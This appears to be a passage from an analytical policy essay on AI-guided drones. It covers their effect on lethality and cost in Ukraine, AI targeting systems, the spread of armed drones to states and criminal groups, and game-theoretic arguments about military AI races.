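Jamming can also change who gets hurt, because it can make drone attacks less precise without stopping them. In December 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, wrote that one electronic "dome" over Kyiv blocked satellite navigation for Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones, and another blocked radio control. He said the drones that still got through used autonomous guidance and hit the city practically "at random". The attacks of 2 December killed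 at least nine people in and around Kyiv, though that toll is not limited to deaths from autonomous drones. Beskrestnov works for one side in the war and UNITED24 has links to the Ukrainian state, but his account fits how these systems work.

### Four measures of lethality

People who call a weapon "more lethal" may mean any of these:

- **Hits per sortie:** the share of flights that hit the intended target.
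- **Targets per day:** how many targets an army can find and strike.
- **Cost per hit:** what it spends, on average, for each successful strike.
- **Civilian deaths:** either the total or the number per strike.

The most widely quoted evidence comes from CSIS, which reported that autonomous navigation on the final approach raised the share of sorties that hit their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that crews needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since a crew needs about eight drones per hit at a 12 per cent hit rate and fewer than two at 75 per cent.

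These figures come from people who use or sell the drones, and the baseline success rate varies. Operators told CSIS that most FPV missions succeeded 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots managed 30 to 50 per cent. In 2024, an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that the rate for manual drones in general had fallen to 30 to 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. An increase to 75 per cent is fivefold from a baseline of 15 per cent but less than twofold from 40 per cent.

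Nobody assigned the drones at random, either. If the scarce guided ones went to better crews or easier targets, part of the improvement is not due to AI. The higher figure may also leave out drones that crashed before guidance took over. Ukraine launches enough drones to settle this quickly by giving guidance modules to randomly chosen crews and counting every launch. For now, the evidence is weaker than that from the laboratory trials in biology, although the reported improvement would have to be greatly exaggerated for guidance to have no effect.

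Some published claims go well beyond the data. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5 per cent. According to the article, a million such drones, each three or four times as likely to hit, would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half of a fleet becomes 3.5 times as effective and the other half doesn't change, the whole fleet becomes about 2.25 times as effective, so a twelvefold increase would also require far more drones.

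A drone can also hit its target without causing casualties. *Ukranian Drones*, an unofficial copy of a press feature, describes a semi-autonomous Bumblebee drone that struck a building after human-piloted drones had missed. It exploded against an outside wall, and it was unclear whether anyone was hurt.

### What a higher hit rate does to cost

The average cost per hit is the price of one drone divided by its hit rate. Suppose a plain FPV drone costs $500 (an invented price). The Fourth Law put the cost of its guidance module at $50 to $100. By contrast, the Pentagon agreed to pay $50 million for 33,000 guidance kits from the US-German company Auterion, according to Euromaidan Press' *33,000 AI strike kits will help Ukraine target Russia’s drones*. That is about $1,500 a kit, though the contract may cover more than hardware.

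| Drone and crew | Price per drone | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, ordinary crew | $500 | 15% | $3,333 |
| No guidance, expert crew | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |
| With a $100 module | $600 | 75% | $800 |
| With a $1,500 kit | $2,000 | 75% | $2,667 |

For an ordinary crew, the cheap module cuts the cost per hit by about three quarters, and the expensive kit saves some money too. For an expert crew, the expensive kit nearly doubles hits per sortie but more than doubles the cost per hit. Guidance lowers the cost per hit only if it raises the hit rate by a larger factor than it raises the price.

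An army might still reasonably buy the expensive kit, because the table leaves out the value of the target, the danger to a crew that has to launch seven drones instead of two, and targets that no pilot could hit by hand. It also leaves out training. CSIS reported that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, so an army with few experts may gain more than one with many.

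Cheaper hits could reduce the number of launches if an army has a fixed list of targets, or increase it if the army starts striking targets that were not worth $3,333 before. An increase seems more likely in a long war, and would mean more strikes even if each became more accurate.

Whether autonomy would increase civilian deaths is disputed. The New York Times' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that operate without human involvement, while some experts consider them safer. A drone that reliably hits the tank its operator chose probably endangers bystanders less than one that loses its signal and crashes nearby. That argument doesn't apply to a drone that picks its own target in a city. Hit rates don't help resolve the dispute because they measure how often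 drones hit their targets, not whether those targets were legitimate.

### How many drones have AI guidance?

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it made nearly 2 million drones of all kinds, according to CSIS. The 33,000 Auterion kits followed in 2025. In April 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the ministry was buying 8,000 Octopus interceptors with automatic terminal guidance (Interfax-Ukraine, *Defense Ministry procuring 8,000 Octopus interceptors*, 2026). These intercept Shahed drones, so better guidance should save lives. In July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall started delivering 50,000 Shrike attack drones, paid for by Germany. Auterion gave that figure to Janes (Rozouvan, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, 2026). The operator still designates the Shrike's target.

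Together these orders come to 101,000 over three years, or about 1 per cent of the 9 million drones in Ukraine's 2026 budget. The real total is surely higher. The Fourth Law said in early 2025 that it was already mass-producing its module for dozens of manufacturers, and Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting on short-range FPV drones to 2025. One deal in 2026 was five times the size of the whole 2024 purchase, which shows vertical proliferation, but a few announced contracts can't show acceleration because they are not a yearly count.

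The evidence on Russia comes mostly from announcements and wreckage. Russian developers said in May 2025 that the Tyuvik had entered serial production, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington. The Tyuvik is a light attack drone that homes in on a target an operator has chosen. By December 2026, Kryzhanivska reports, some Russian designs could find, select and strike targets without an operator. They ran on a single-board computer like those hobbyists use, and a Chinese equivalent of that computer costs about $100. Parts this cheap also affect who can acquire such weapons, as the next section discusses.

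Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst, estimated that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours in early December. He thinks Russia is using the city to test and adjust AI guidance. The daylight launches fit his explanation because the drones' cameras work better then, though the drones are also easier to shoot down. The launches also fit a wish to frighten people, and Luzghin thinks Russia is doing both.

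### Swarms

A large group of drones is a swarm in the technical sense only if the drones communicate, divide up the work and adjust to one another, so that if one crashes, another takes over its target. In March 2025 CSIS found only small-scale experiments with such swarms in Ukraine.

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Russia has since put mesh networks on long-range drones that carry cameras. Each drone in such a network can relay signals for the others, which can extend a human pilot's reach deep into enemy territory. The same technology that a swarm would need may therefore keep a person in control.

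China is also working on swarms. Its Jiutian, a large drone meant to carry and release many smaller ones, made its first successful flight in December 2025, according to Creutz. That flight doesn't show that the smaller drones can cooperate.

True swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, would mostly increase the number of targets a force can attack per day. One pilot can fly only one FPV drone at a time, so flying ten at once takes ten pilots. One person could supervise a swarm of ten, but would have a tenth of the attention to give to each drone. In practice, that person would probably be "on the loop" at best, able to intervene to stop an attack but not approving each one.

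### Software that proposes targets

A decision-support system proposes targets or plans, and a human approves or rejects them. It contains no weapon and may run in a data centre hundreds of kilometres from the fighting. It can still have a larger effect than a better drone, because an army has to find targets before it can strike them.

Much of the gain from AI comes from processing intelligence faster. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, transcribes intercepted Russian calls, picks out names and places, and puts them on a map for drone crews to check. Its founder told CSIS that it cut the human labour involved by 99 per cent, but this is a seller's estimate and doesn't show whether drones hit more targets.

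Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza is the best-known case of AI-assisted targeting. The most detailed account appeared in April 2024 in the Israeli magazine *+972*, whose reporter Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong in about one case in ten. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools that help analysts.

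At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. If a tenth were wrong, the system would have misidentified 18 people, and checking that the targets were men would catch few of those mistakes. Measures of lethality can also differ most sharply when targets are approved this quickly. In an invented example, analysts propose 10 targets a day and get 5 per cent wrong, while software proposes 100 and gets 3 per cent wrong. The software is more accurate, but mistaken strikes rise from one every two days to three a day.

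*The Wall Street Journal* and Axios reported that the American military used Anthropic's Claude, a commercial language model, in wartime operations in Iran in 2026. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic hours earlier in a dispute over how the military could use the model. According to Hiebert's summary of the reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Claude ran inside Maven Smart System, a military planning platform made by the software company Palantir, and helped assess intelligence, plan strikes and work through possible battlefield situations.

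This shows that the US military considered the model useful enough to keep using it during a public quarrel with its maker. A list of tasks doesn't show how many targets the software proposed, how many of its proposals people rejected, or whether American forces struck more targets a day than they would have with older tools. The difference between using such software and striking more targets also matters for proliferation, because a government can buy a planning platform without acquiring any new weapons.

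### Where does an autonomous weapon begin?

**The Kargu-2 in Libya.** A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's government had hunted retreating troops in 2020 with armed drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel wrote that operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link. That alone doesn't show that the drones chose their own targets, because a drone that has locked on to a target a human chose doesn't need a link either. The panel also called the capability "fire, forget and find", which suggests that the drone searches for targets itself. But the panel didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in this way, and the manufacturer, STM, has said that an operator must approve each attack. The Kargu-2 may well be able to act as an autonomous weapon, but the evidence that it did so in Libya is thin.

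If an operator selects a truck and the drone finishes the attack after jamming cuts its link, the drone isn't an autonomous weapon under the definition, because the operator chose the target. Even so, nobody can call off the attack if a school bus pulls up beside the truck. If the drone loses sight of the truck and picks another vehicle, it becomes an autonomous weapon. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report from December 2026, quotes Beskrestnov on what Russian drones do when Ukrainian jamming affects them. The standard program makes them keep searching for a target while they have fuel, and another makes them strike anywhere. A drone running the standard program is an autonomous weapon from the moment it starts choosing a target. One that strikes anywhere may not meet the definition, because it selects nothing,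 but it is at least as dangerous to civilians.

How a drone is classified also depends on software settings that outsiders rarely see. The Hornet, a drone that Ukrainian units use against supply convoys, looks the same whether or not a human chose its target. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says its partial AI guidance lets it select its target independently, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

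On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Ukrainian military officials and forensic specialists concluded that AI had chosen the final target. Kun.uz's *Toʻliq sunʼiy intellekt boshqaruvidagi Rossiya droni Ukrainada 3 nafar tinch aholini oʻldirgan* (2026) gives their reasons, citing a *New York Times* investigation. Molniya drones recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals back to base. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators also found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage, with unencrypted, still-readable object-recognition software.

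A drone without a radio link could still have been flying to coordinates that a human had entered, so the missing antenna does not by itself prove that it was autonomous. The recognition software makes that explanation less likely. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that operators had directed the drone beforehand, so people had at least some say in where it went. It may also have missed its target. NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that it crashed into a wall on its way to the petrol station and that the debris killed the three people. The investigators belong to one side of the war, but physical evidence from several wrecks makes this a much stronger case than Libya, and probably the best-documented killing by an autonomous weapon so far. Dubow's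 *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (2026) is more cautious in its text than in its title, saying that this "may be the first case" of Russia using such a drone.

An officer who approves names from a list counts as a human in the loop, so a system like Lavender falls outside the definition however little time the officer spends. A rule that only requires human approval would not restrict it. A better test is whether the officer's decision could change the outcome. That depends on whether the officer has information the software did not use, enough time to consider it, and real freedom to refuse. An officer who rejects none of a thousand proposals may have excellent software or may not be checking. An inspector can't tell which from the approval rate alone, but could compare a sample of approvals with what investigators later learned about the targets.

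The four cases show why people disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in use. In November 2026 activists said that armed drones able to strike independently had been deployed in select instances but not widely, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This is a fair description of drones that choose their own targets, but drones that complete an attack after a human has chosen the target are already common.

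### Have drones changed war less than people claim?

Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV drone team for six months from late 2024, became one of the better-known sceptics. He wrote in *War on the Rocks* that he had arrived excited and left somewhat disillusioned, partly because of jamming. He also argued that a cheaper weapon, such as a mortar, could have hit most of the targets his team hit. If he is right, counting drone hits exaggerates what drones add, because other weapons would have hit many of the same targets.

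Other evidence also suggests a smaller change. Kateryna Mykhalko, who directs an association of Ukrainian defence manufacturers, told CSIS that Ukrainian forces use small drones to wear down the defences around an important target before artillery strikes it, rather than to replace artillery. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that the AI revolution on the battlefield had not yet arrived. Any advantage may also be brief. According to Kryzhanivska, a Ukrainian officer said in December 2026 that light mid-range drones with warheads of up to five kilograms could no longer disrupt supplies as they once had.

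Axe replies that Jajcay was right at the time but that AI terminal guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. A Ukrainian pilot known as Mex said in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) that without the extra guidance, his crew could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

Solving the jamming problem would not answer Jajcay's point about mortars. A stronger reply is that "middle-strike" drones hit targets no mortar can reach. By Axe's account, they began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly in spring 2026, in a zone about 150 miles deep. Journalists at France 24 examined 13 videos of Hornet strikes and found that nine took place more than 80 kilometres from the front line. Units choose which videos to post, so the sample can't show how often Hornets miss, but it shows that they can hit moving trucks at ranges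 where Ukraine previously had few options, and those were expensive.

AI guidance has probably changed attacks on supply lines more than fighting at the front, where mortars and artillery can often do the same job. Its effect on the war as a whole is much harder to judge, partly because other weapons have been improving at the same time. Russian guided bombs, for example, became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. The researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) attributed the improvement to upgraded satellite navigation, not AI.

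## How AI-enabled weapons reach more states and armed groups

Drones that choose their own targets need an onboard computer, and a suitable one costs about $100, so cost alone will not keep these drones from most governments, or from many militias and drug cartels. Armed drones have already spread widely through foreign sales, local factories, online shops, free software and fighters who move between wars. It is much harder to establish whether AI has spread with them.

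### Exports, copies, parts and people

Arms exports leave the clearest record. Turkey is now the main exporter of medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which are large, reusable aircraft that a crew flies by remote control. *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a country-by-country list by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, shows that 24 states have got their first armed MALE drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. The group's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) found that by March 2025 Turkey had supplied at least ten African states in just over three years, and that several of those states had killed civilians in strikes on insurgents.

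Under a licence or a joint venture, the buyer can make the weapon at home. Turkey reported in May 2026 that it had signed a contract for a plant in Kazakhstan to produce its Anka drones, and in September Serbia opened a factory to assemble Israeli ones. The customer's engineers keep what they have learned even if the supplier later refuses to sell more aircraft or spare parts. States can also copy a weapon without a contract. In 2023 Iran displayed a drone that many analysts thought looked like a clone of the American Reaper.

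Small armed drones mostly bypass the arms trade. Insurgents can buy commercial models for under $1,000 and fit them with explosives, according to BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups*. Austin Doctor (2026) of NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre, said that Mexican cartels face fewer limits when buying drone parts than guns. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026) found that armed groups in Myanmar rely on commercial components, open-source knowledge and improvised workshops, and share what they learn through informal networks. DIIS's *Non-state armed groups in the sky* points out that export controls work poorly because the parts have civilian uses and reach buyers by roundabout routes.

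Software doesn't need to be shipped. An armed group can download an open-weight model as easily as anyone else. It may also be able to copy software from wreckage, since investigators found readable recognition software in the Russian drones that crashed in Zaporizhzhia.

Experienced fighters can pass on skills that are harder to download. Mexican criminal groups have sought out former Colombian soldiers to improve how they attach explosives to drones, according to Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*. In 2025 Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating reports that people with cartel links had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that people gain tacit knowledge in war zones that they can't get from open-source AI, such as how to get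 past an enemy's defences.

### Cost and reorganisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that a military innovation spreads quickly if it costs little and requires little reorganisation. It spreads slowly if it requires a lot of money or reorganisation, and more slowly still if it requires both. Aircraft carriers required both, so few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing was cheap, but groups had to change how they operated, and some older groups with settled habits, such as the Provisional IRA, never adopted it.

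A quadcopter that drops grenades is cheap and hovers by itself, so a gang can start using one without reorganising much. Horowitz's theory therefore predicts that such drones will spread fast and reach small groups as well as states, and they have. Groups can reorganise later. The Jalisco cartel (CJNG), for example, now has a "Drone Operators" unit with its own insignia, according to CSIS's *Illicit Innovation*.

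MALE drones require more training and support, and some governments bought them before being ready to use them. Niger received six in May 2022 but was still building a base and training pilots and image analysts. By 2019, crashes and maintenance problems had reportedly left Iraq with one working Chinese drone. Jordan put its six up for sale. Other owners seem to have hired the expertise they lacked. Drone Wars UK reports that contractors probably fly the drones at one airbase in eastern Libya.

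An integrated targeting network requires still more reorganisation. Ukraine's Delta system gives soldiers a shared picture of the battlefield in an ordinary web browser. IISS (2026), a London research institute, notes that Delta benefits from fast satellite internet and helps lower ranks make decisions faster. An army whose officers hoard information, or won't let junior staff act on it, could install the same software and gain little. Horowitz's theory implies that such networks should spread slowly, mainly to rich states and to armies that war has forced to change.

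AI guidance for a small drone looks more like the quadcopter. A $100 module adds little to the drone's price and may reduce the training a pilot needs, so the theory predicts that guidance will spread to armed groups fairly soon, as cheap drones did.

### How many states and groups have armed drones?

The Australian Army Research Centre counts three states with armed drones in 2010. Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) found that 22 states acquired them from 2013 to 2021. If the first three were still the only owners at the end of 2012, about 25 states had armed drones by the end of 2021. In November 2026, Drone Wars UK listed 54 states with armed medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones.

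On those figures, the spread accelerated from about 2.4 new owners a year in the first period to about six a year in the second. But it slowed on the stricter test, as the growth rate fell from about 27 per cent a year to 17 per cent. The comparison is rough because it combines different sources and some states on the list may not be able to fly what they bought. Turkish sales explain most of the recent increase, and there is little reason to attribute it to AI, since crews fly these aircraft remotely.

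Counts of states with armed drones can depend more on which drones are included than on how many states have acquired them. The Australian Army Research Centre says that 118 states now have armed drones, compared with more than 40 in 2024. An increase that large in about two years is unlikely, so the higher figure probably includes smaller types that the earlier count left out.

Drone purchases in Africa don't appear to have accelerated recently either. Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) summarises a dataset of 1,959 drones that 34 countries have acquired since 1980, more than half of them since 2020. The countries acquired the most in 2022 (247) and 2020 (237). They averaged about 114 a year in the other years from 2021 to 2026, although some recent deals may not be public yet and the 2026 data cover only part of the year.

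The broadest count of armed groups using drones comes from ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence. Its *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) reports that 469 non-state groups had used drones in attacks at least once in the past five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. It describes the growth since 2020 as exponential, but 58 would be a marked slowdown if the other 411 groups all started in the previous four years, an average of 103 a year. ACLED may still find more groups that started in 2025. The running total also can't fall when groups disband or stop using drones.

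The Institute for Economics and Peace reports on its website, Vision of Humanity, that between 2018 and 2023 the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40, and the number of non-state groups from 6 to 91. The number of groups grew about 15-fold, while the number of states grew two and a half times, which is consistent with cheap drones spreading more easily than expensive ones.

Recorded drone strikes rose 115-fold between 2018 and 2025, according to the institute's latest index, cited in Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. But Security Management's *Global Peacefulness is Deteriorating* (2026) reports that the war between Russia and Ukraine accounts for about four in five of the strikes since 2018. The rise therefore mostly reflects how heavily two armies use drones, and is little evidence of how many other actors have them.

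These counts do not include whether a drone carried AI, so the share that did is unknown. For armed groups, there is not even a list of announced orders like Ukraine's.

### Russia, Iran, North Korea and China

The war in Ukraine has also created a network through which Russia, China, Iran and North Korea exchange drone knowledge. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, according to Kempkey and colleagues. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian industrial zone that builds Shahed-type drones, an Iranian design. Those workers could take production skills home with them. The four countries also trade battlefield lessons and help one another evade sanctions.

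Kempkey and colleagues add that lessons from Russia's use of Shahed drones in Ukraine improve the weapons that Iran later gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. They cite an article from November 2022, soon after Russia began launching the drones, so the claim was partly a forecast at the time.

Some of the technology uses AI. Russia's Lancet drones, for example, carry computers made by the American company Nvidia, which recognise targets on the final approach. But most of what Kempkey and colleagues describe, such as electronics, labour and aircraft designs, would help the recipients even without AI.

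Several foreign suppliers have armed both sides of Sudan's civil war with drones, and drone attacks have become more frequent and deadlier. According to ACLED figures in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026), drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025. Drone deaths rose by 600 per cent and drone attacks by 81 per cent, so deaths per attack almost quadrupled. ACLED says Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt supply the army's drone technology, while networks with links to the United Arab Emirates supply the rival Rapid Support Forces.

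Larger drones could explain part of that rise. Turkey reportedly delivered its heavy Akinci model to Sudan's army in late 2024. Attacks on crowded places could explain more of it. Neither explanation requires AI, and the death toll alone can't show whether any of the drones used it.

### Mexico and Colombia

One of the few published series on how fast drone attacks spread among criminal groups comes from Mexico's defence ministry. Kempkey and colleagues cite the figures, and CSIS also reports them. The count stops halfway through 2023, so the table shows two possible totals for that year.

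| Year | Attacks | Increase | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | | |
| 2021 | 107 | 102 | 21.4 |
| 2022 | 233 | 126 | 2.2 |
| 2023, if the second half matched the first | 520 | 287 | 2.2 |
| 2023, if 260 was the total for the year | 260 | 27 | 1.1 |

If the second half of 2023 was like the first, the number of attacks rose by more each year, but the growth rate did not increase. It fell sharply after the first year, when attacks were starting from almost nothing, and then held steady as attacks multiplied by about 2.2 each year. However, Armament Research Services' *Mexican Drug Cartel Use of UAV-delivered Munitions* gives 260 for 2023 without limiting the figure to the first half. If that is right, the spread slowed on both measures.

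Later figures come mainly from ACLED, which relies heavily on news reports. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) summarises an NCITE study that used ACLED's data and found 221 incidents from 2021 to 2025, far fewer than the 600 the ministry had counted in the first two and a half years of that period. Joining the two series would therefore show a large but false drop in attacks.

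Latin Times' *Trump Administration Weighs Drone Strikes on Mexican Cartels* reported 77 attacks, up from 35 a year earlier, apparently for 2024 and 2023. In CTC Sentinel (2026), Sandra Pellegrini of ACLED counted at least 54 strikes in 2026 by early September, roughly in line with the year before and on pace for about 80 by the end of the year. Attacks seem to have more than doubled in 2024 and then levelled off. The levelling-off may not be real, because fear of the cartels leads some journalists to censor themselves, but these counts don't support the idea that AI has recently made attacks much easier.

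Drone attacks in Colombia started later than in Mexico and have grown faster. ACLED recorded one in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 in the same years, according to The Guardian. The ministry's 2025 figure is more than double ACLED's, but both counts rose steeply. Amaya reports that more than 72 per cent of the roughly 670 armed-drone events ACLED has recorded across Latin America since 2018 took place after the start of 2025. Attacks have therefore continued to spread in the region even though Mexico's count has been flat.

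Kempkey and colleagues conclude that fighters have so far carried "human skill, not AI knowledge" out of war zones. The timing in Mexico supports this, because attacks had already risen from 5 to 233 a year by the time ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. They acknowledge that the rise also came before the reports of cartel members training in Ukraine. Local practice and cheaper drones probably explain more of the rise. Pellegrini suggests that attacks have also grown since 2024 because pressure from the security forces has pushed criminal groups towards weapons they can use from a distance.

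### Jammers and other defences

Counter-drone equipment is also spreading, to criminal groups as well as governments. CSIS describes a photograph of a Sinaloa Cartel member carrying a drone jammer that sells for about $100,000. Mexico's defence minister said in 2026 that the army had 165 counter-drone systems along the northern border. Colombia plans a $1.7 billion "anti-drone shield", according to FIU's *Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Policies and Efforts*. CSIS warns that as governments buy more of this equipment, more of it may end up with the groups it is meant to stop.

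Large drones have become easier to stop in the Middle East. Small Wars Journal reports that the Houthis and Iran, despite having limited air defences, have brought down more than 70 American Predators and Reapers, together worth over $1 billion. A government that buys a similar aircraft may find it useful only against enemies who can't shoot it down. Small drones are cheap enough to lose in large numbers, so jammers matter more against them.

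Jamming also gives armed groups a reason to seek AI guidance, but so far their better-documented response has been to control drones by cable. CJNG has experimented with fibre-optic control, according to the NCITE study. General Hugo Alejandro López Barreto, the commander of Colombia's armed forces, said that groups there were using wire-guided drones (Latin America Reports' *Colombia's top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones* (2026)).

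### Signs that AI is speeding up the spread

If AI is helping armed groups adopt drones, groups new to drones should need less pilot training, and more of their attacks should succeed despite jamming. Crews and manufacturers in Ukraine have reported both effects, but the evidence from elsewhere is much weaker.

Armed groups still seem to value skilled people, since a cartel would have less reason to send someone to a foreign war for FPV training if cheap software could already replace a good pilot. The apparent first FPV attack by a Mexican cartel, in April 2025, failed. Accounts of attacks conflict. Experts told CNN in 2026 that there were no reports of criminal groups in Latin America using "kamikaze" drones, but Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* describes CJNG flying an explosive-laden drone into a prosecutors' compound in October 2025. Brookings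 treats AI navigation for smuggling drones as a future development.

The clearest report of AI in Colombia concerns the army. In October 2025 it launched a battalion with drones that can reportedly recognise faces and follow vehicles, according to *State response*, a page by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). The battalion has 400 pilots for about 400 drones, so AI has not yet let it operate with fewer pilots than drones.

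A drone that gets through jamming is not necessarily guided by AI, because a drone controlled by cable would get through as well. In Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups*, an analyst says that offline AI tools are helping armed groups in the Sahel avoid jamming and produce training material. One example is Mistral, a language model, which might explain how to avoid a jammer or help write a manual, but is not the kind of software that steers a drone to its target. Al Habtoor Research Centre describes newer drones with AI-enabled visual navigation, which would be the right kind of software, but it doesn't say how many groups have it.

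Wreckage would be better evidence, as it was in Zaporizhzhia. Mexican forces already seize many drones and could publish each year how many of them carry recognition software and have neither a cable nor an antenna. Researchers could also compare how long new groups take to carry out their first successful attack with and without AI guidance.

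## Great-power competition as a reason to refuse limits

States that make AI-enabled weapons could slow their spread by agreeing to limit them, but many expect their rivals to keep building them. Kmentt (2025) concedes in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* that mistrust makes many states reluctant to accept rules their competitors might ignore. He directs disarmament policy at Austria's foreign ministry and wants a treaty, so he has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

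The argument from competition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Military AI gives a large advantage.
2. Rivals will build it whatever we do.
3. Restraint by one side alone is worse than a race.
4. We should therefore refuse limits.

American officials have made parts of this argument bluntly. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said that military AI "is going to be a race" in which "speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that doesn't reliably do what people want). Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Lawfare quotes both men in an article that disputes the idea of a race.

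The argument was common in Washington before either man took office. In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security warned about China's progress and called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Many of its members came from the technology industry, which stood to gain from the extra money.

### Two games

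Political scientists often model this problem as a game in which two states each choose to limit a weapon or build it, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is a better result for that state.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both limit | 3 each | 5 each |
| Both build | 1 each | 1 each |
| Build while the other limits | 5 | 3 |
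| Limit while the other builds | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by building weapons, no matter what its rival does. Building raises its payoff from 3 to 5 if the rival holds back, and from 0 to 1 if the rival builds. Both states therefore build and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if neither built. Trust doesn't help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still build.

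Swapping the 5 and the 3 produces the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. Each state now prefers to limit if the other does too. If the rival limits with probability *p*, limiting gives 5*p* on average, and building gives 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Limiting is better when 5*p* > 1 + 2*p*, or when *p* is above one third.

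In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used both games to explain why states that want peace may still arm. A state that believes it is in a stag hunt arms only out of fear, so evidence that its rival will show restraint can change its mind. The same evidence makes arming more tempting if the state believes it is in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because it then wants the lead.

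Officials' statements point to both games. In January 2026, Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", according to the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame. A state in a prisoner's dilemma seeks dominance, but Vance's fear of Chinese control would make sense in either game. It would be more revealing to ask a government whether it would sign a treaty if it were certain that its rivals would comply.

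Both games simplify a great deal, and *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that they are usually inadequate models of international conflict. They are still useful here because the argument from competition is a claim about what each side gains from each outcome.

### When the game repeats

Rivals usually face the same choice many times. Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each limits its weapons until the other builds, then builds every year after that. Each state counts next year's result as *w* times as important as this year's, where *w* is between 0 and 1. This weight is low if a government cares little about the future or doubts that the rivalry will last.

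A state that always limits gets 3 a year. A state that breaks the agreement gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when:

3 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, and therefore:

*w* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

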